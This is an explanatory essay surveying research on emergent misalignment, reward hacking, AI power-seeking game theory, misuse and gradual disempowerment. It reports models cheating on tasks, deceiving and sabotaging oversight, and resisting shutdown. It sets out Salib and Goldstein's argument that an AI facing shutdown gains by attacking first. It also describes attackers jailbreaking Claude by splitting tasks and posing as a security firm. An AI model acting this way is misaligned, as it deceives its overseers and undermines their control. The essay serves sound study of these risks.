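Developers have no reason to train a chatbot on deliberately insecure code, but reward hacking happens by accident. Anthropic examined this more realistic route in its November 2025 paper "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses to develop Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. When the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose sharply on every test, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in other ways. It began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary bad actors, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

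Anthropic's remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the wider misalignment and that Anthropic has used it in training its products. Cheating that is allowed is little evidence of the cheat's character, so the remedy's success supports the explanation in terms of characters.

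The method has weaknesses. In one of their smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved better without that instruction but misbehaved under some innocent ones, including one to be a direct, honest assistant. In other experiments, the problem shrank but did not disappear when the training used the model's own answers or included written reasoning. Both changes make the training more like Anthropic's.

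Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. These models gave no malicious answers on the main test, but they deceived people more and were more willing to sabotage oversight. Deception and sabotage help a cheating model avoid being caught, so they are weaker evidence of malice than praise for Nazis, which doesn't help with any programming task.

### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

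Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that online speculation about misaligned AI could be self-fulfilling. A model might learn from it that powerful AI systems tend to be misaligned, and then behave that way itself. Bostrom's and Russell's arguments are presumably part of that speculation.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four fairly small language models from scratch and varying only the texts about AI. For two of the models, they added machine-written documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These made up about 1% of the training data. They gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They had written the extra documents with some of these scenarios in mind and held out the others.

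| Texts about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models worse, but adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The difference lasted after the researchers turned the models into chatbots. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the chatbot trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with extra texts about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained with extra texts about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may suppress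 bad behaviour more easily if a model has already seen plenty of it.

These models were far less capable than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The misaligned option usually offered something like survival or more resources, so the experiment is better evidence about power-seeking than about malice.

The results also suggest how human writing could make a model care about people. Human writing contains nurses, apologies and moral arguments as well as villains, so a model can learn a kind character from it as well as a cruel one. Wang and colleagues' repair supports this, since a few examples of secure code improved the model's behaviour well beyond programming. But Tice and colleagues found that their texts about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment when they later trained it on narrowly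 harmful data.

### Is any of this malice?

A malicious system would keep looking for ways to hurt people as circumstances changed, and it would give up other goals to do so. Nobody has shown this behaviour in emergently misaligned models. Most tests collect single answers to questions, and changing the format or retraining the model a little removes most of the hostility.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found no consistent character across six versions of a model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful data. They asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or of a misaligned one fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad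 legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

The model trained on insecure code also picked out its own harmful answers only 14% of the time when it saw them beside an alternative. It might have been hiding what it was. Weckauff and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that some training may change what a model does without much changing how it describes itself.

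Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning making the models less coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) scored the coherence of models' answers from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code cut Qwen3's score from 99 to 51, but training on secure code cut it to 46, so both kinds of fine-tuning did the damage. GPT-4o still scored 96 after training on insecure code, so incoherence can't explain its hostile answers.

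GPT-4o's hostile behaviour is best explained as the model acting out a character, which is more organised than a shallow pattern of words but much less stable than a final goal. Acting like a villain is fairly harmless in a chat window, but an agent that can send emails and change files could do as much damage during the act as a truly hostile one. However, the serious misconduct of AI agents in 2026 looked instrumental, since they mostly lied and broke into computers to complete their tasks.

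### A reversed sign

A system could acquire harm as a final goal without learning it from any villain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI paper, describes how a programming mistake did this on a small scale. The researchers were training a model to write text that people would rate highly. Roughly, the objective was

r − βD,

where r is the predicted rating, D measures how far the text departs from the model's normal writing, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty keeps the text readable. Reversing the whole objective would have rewarded strange text and produced nonsense, but the same mistake reversed the penalty a second time and so restored it. The model was therefore maximising

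−r − βD,

which meant writing fluent text that people would hate. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit writing, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it had to continue. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when the training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output".

The reversed model did so badly because it had learned accurately what people disliked. Suppose a scale of human welfare scores a flourishing future at 100, extinction at 0 and a world of endless suffering at −1,000. An indifferent system ignores the scale and might cause extinction as a by-product. A system that maximises human welfare with the sign reversed would choose the world of suffering and keep people alive, because the dead can't suffer. It would be malicious in the sense used here, though it need not feel hatred.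 A more accurate description of human values therefore makes a system safer if it is built correctly, but worse if the sign is reversed.

A complete reversal should be easy to notice, because a weak system with a reversed objective would fail its first tests. Anyone awake to watch the 2019 model's training could have stopped it, and the paper suggests letting any rater halt training, as Toyota's workers can halt an assembly line. The danger would be greater if the objective reversed late, in an already capable system, or only in untested situations.

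Reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, can learn a reversal of this kind. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that researchers deliberately trained on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful one was labelled as better. A reward model trained only on medical pairs also scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of legal pairs and every pair about safety at home, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships. A chatbot trained directly on the same medical pairs changed less. It gave the harmful answer a higher probability in 42% or 70% of legal pairs, depending on the training method, up from 15% before training. A developer who tested such a reward model only on relationships might not realise how thoroughly it had reversed on other topics.

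### Reasons to strike first

Salib and Goldstein describe a kind of hostility that can arise without malice or a malfunction. They consider an AI that can plan strategically, has roughly human abilities and has different goals from its owner. Even if the difference is modest, the owner has good reason to shut the AI down, because a system whose goals overlap 80% with the owner's is worth more than one with a 40% overlap. The law treats the AI as property and would help the owner. The AI therefore has reason to disable anyone who might intervene, and people who realise this have even more reason to act first.

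They model the situation as a game. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the people's. Attacking means trying to permanently remove the other side's power. For people, this includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

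If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks only to get a higher payoff.

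Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. To make obedience worthwhile, people would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving up that much would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, so no such bargain would work. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that required people to give up a lot.

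This is why they propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A grand peace treaty would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine, and the prospect of many future trades makes peace more valuable.

Suppose that trade would eventually bring each side an extra 2,500. Peace is then worth 5,500 to each side, more than a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein hope the law would also help by giving both sides a stable expectation of peace.

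They acknowledge that different payoffs would produce a different game, and that current systems are too weak for this kind of conflict. The argument also assumes that the AI has a lasting goal it couldn't achieve if it were switched off. The models that resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiment mostly stopped resisting after a clear instruction, which a player in this game would not do.

The payoffs also leave out any concern the AI might have for people. Suppose it added a fraction w of people's payoff to its own. Leaving peaceful people alone would be worth 3,000 + 3,000w to it, and attacking them would still be worth 5,000, so it would leave them alone only if w were above two-thirds. The very slight concern that Christiano thought might save people from an all-powerful system would not be enough here, because an AI that people could still switch off would have much more to lose by leaving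 them alone.

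## Are malicious people a greater danger than indifferent machines?

Some critics worry more about AI systems that obey malicious people than about systems that disobey their owners. A dictator could ask an obedient system to find every dissident in the country, or a terrorist could ask it for a new disease, and the better it served them, the more it would harm everyone else. These critics argue that Bostrom and Russell focus on machines that fail to do what people want, when the chief danger is people who want to do harm.

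### What Bostrom and Russell say about misuse

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes two ways a superintelligence might end up without the goal of benefiting humanity. He first mentions that its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, and then that well-meaning programmers might make a mistake and produce a paperclip maximiser. He argues that everyone should get a significant share of the benefits, which could be so vast that even a tiny share would give each person a very long and very good life. This is a good reason to share for people who want comfort, but not for people who want to rule others.

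In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two problems of delegation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises. A sponsor needs developers who will carry out the sponsor's wishes, and the developers need an AI that will carry out theirs. Solving the second problem does not solve the first. For example, a government could fund a perfectly obedient AI that obeys its engineers rather than the government.

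Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world, removes the safeguards from an AI system, and destroys the world by accident. This malicious person is dangerous because he releases a machine that is indifferent to human welfare. Russell is not optimistic about stopping such people, a problem he compares to fighting malware.

A malicious person might also get a machine that works as Russell intends. In the basic assistance game, the machine serves one person. If that person wants to poison his neighbour, the machine does best by helping him. Its uncertainty about his preferences would lead it to ask him for details, but not to refuse. Russell answers that a machine whose actions affect several people must take all their preferences into account, including the neighbour's.

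In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life wins every time. Adding up preferences doesn't guarantee this. Suppose dying is worth −1,000 to the victim and each of 2,000 fanatics values the killing at 1. The total is +1,000. To protect the victim, designers must discount malicious preferences, as Harsanyi suggested, or give the victim a right that no total can override. Either is a moral rule, so adding it means "putting in values," which Russell calls exactly the mistake to avoid, though a rule against murder puts in far fewer values than a complete system of ethics would.

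### Does alignment make misuse easier?

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system may seize power for the reasons Bostrom gives if it is misaligned, and whoever directs it may use it to seize power if it is aligned. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing other goals, so making systems controllable removes an obstacle for him too.

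They think the dilemma can be escaped. Alignment always means alignment with somebody, and a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter would have no outsiders to harm. It also matters whether the system follows its owners when they change their minds. A system that only shares their present goals is harder to redirect towards a new crime, though it may become misaligned as their goals change.

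They argue that, in practice, many alignment methods can serve almost any purpose. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, a variant in which a language model supplies the feedback. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity and can make the model either more or less honest, for example. Ordinary users can't do this to a model on a company's servers, but the company's engineers can, and so can anyone who steals the model. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can change the model this way.

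The risk of misuse complicates Russell's advice to build machines that accept correction, because such a machine may also accept it from a thief. A machine that protects its goals, as Bostrom fears, may be harder to misuse.

More misuse doesn't have to mean more danger overall. Let a be the chance that a powerful system is aligned, t the chance that a misaligned one causes a catastrophe, and m the chance that people use an aligned one to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is

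(1 − a)t + am.

With t at 50% and m at 10%, raising a from 50% to 90% increases misuse risk from 5% to 9% but cuts total risk from 30% to 14%. Better alignment lowers the total whenever m is smaller than t. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that a rise in misuse risk is not by itself enough reason to give up on alignment.

They suggest three ways to ease the trade-off:

- **Robustness** keeps a system's behaviour stable when users try to trick it. The drawback is that a very robust system with a bad goal would be harder to correct.
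- **AI control** means restricting and monitoring a system so that it can't do much harm even if it tries. Information about who is using the system, and how, could help to catch misuse as well.
- **Governance** seems to them especially important, because measures such as slowing competitive races, requiring independent risk assessments and making companies liable for harm can reduce both risks at once.

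Publishing a model's weights helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from monopolising the technology, but it also gives criminals a copy they can retrain.

### What misuse has looked like so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on organisations. The attackers chose about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks and told Claude it was working for a security firm testing defences.

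This is good evidence that people can get a model to help with serious crimes despite its safety training. It is weaker evidence of how much AI adds to the harm, because a state-sponsored group could have hired more hackers. The account also comes from the company that makes Claude, and outsiders had few technical details to check. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

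The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming, though it is less conclusive than it may seem. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices were asked to carry out laboratory tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

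Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant either. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots turned novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not test newer models or trained scientists.

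A small group could do more lasting harm by taking over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A general with obedient robots, for example, would not need troops who were willing to fire on a crowd.

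"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A leader could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups no matter who asks, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems. Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way, so the argument relies on how past coups worked and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The AI would not have to be superintelligent, only able to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires.

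### Could people lose power without an enemy?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and voluntary cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting and consumer choice, though those matter as well. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

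People could lose control to AI without anyone wanting that to happen. Suppose AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. A company that keeps human workers and managers loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and rich companies can pay for campaigns against any law that would slow the process.

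People might not notice their disempowerment at first, because they could be getting richer. For example, if an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while people's income rises from 60 to 100, they can buy more than before, but their share falls from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If competition for land and energy then triples the price of what people need, their 100 units will buy only as much as 33 did before. Their disempowerment is then absolute, and they may struggle to feed themselves in a very rich economy.

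Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroys the people who believe in it has usually died with them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such an ideology might last longer and do more harm if AI systems could keep spreading it.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the argument. Few of them work or serve in armies, but democratic governments pay them large sums because they vote. This suggests that political rights can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and a population that no longer worked would have no such allies.

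It also matters who owns the machines. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, some people remain in control, and the result looks more like an oligarchy than a world without human influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners will hand over more and more decisions, because those who insist on checking everything will fall behind. That seems plausible for a firm trading shares, but it is less obvious that the owners would also stop choosing what to do with the profits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

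In an interview with the NZ Herald, Russell suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit, "a machine that has human components". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* credits the inventor Danny Hillis with the comparison. An oil company can damage the climate even if all its employees are kind, because the damage hardly affects its profits.

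The analogy illustrates harm without malice well, but it is rough. Oil companies sell fuel that people want to buy, so their customers share responsibility for the result. Governments can also tax or ban a harmful product, as they did with leaded petrol. And because corporations are made up of people, employees can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen once those employees are gone. Unlike Russell's argument, theirs doesn't require a fixed objective, since competition can push many organisations in a direction that none of them chose.

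Russell also worries about a gentler decline, which he counts as a form of misuse. People might let machines manage everything until they forgot how to manage for themselves, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Well-designed machines might refuse to help too much, but people who dislike effort could ask for machines that would do more for them.

### Which danger is greater?

The four dangers differ in more than their probability.

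| Danger | Evidence by late 2026 | Possible scale | Could people recover? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An indifferent system takes control | Smaller misconduct by AI agents | Everyone | Probably not | Better goals, testing, AI control |
| Criminals, terrorists or states use AI in attacks | Real cyberattacks, weak evidence on biology | From one victim to millions or more | Usually, as a society | Monitoring, limits on access, policing |
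| A small group seizes power | Arguments from past coups | A country, perhaps the world | Perhaps not, if AI enforces its rule | Audits, shared access, legal limits |
| Institutions stop depending on people | An argument about incentives | Everyone | Less easily as time passes | Redistribution, protection of political rights |

Misuse is the clearest danger today, since people already use AI to commit crimes. But most criminals want money or secrets, and even most tyrants want living subjects. An indifferent system with enough power would have no such reason to avoid causing human extinction.

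The ranking depends on how one weighs a likely harm against a much larger but less likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of AI has a 10% chance of killing a million people over some period, which gives an expected 100,000 deaths. A takeover that killed all eight billion people would match that figure at a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Someone who thinks a takeover is likelier than that should rank it higher on this measure, while someone who thinks the scenario is confused should not. Nobody has a reliable figure for either danger. The comparison also leaves out future generations and harms other than death, such as life under a permanent dictatorship.

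Whether a dictatorship backed by AI could be reversed is also a matter of judgement. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, his supporters deserted him or another country defeated him. AI might prevent the desertions, but we can't tell from history how long such a regime would last.

The remedies are easier to compare than the probabilities. Training a system to care about people does little to stop a thief from retraining it, and protecting it from theft doesn't correct a bad goal it already has. Gradual disempowerment needs other measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
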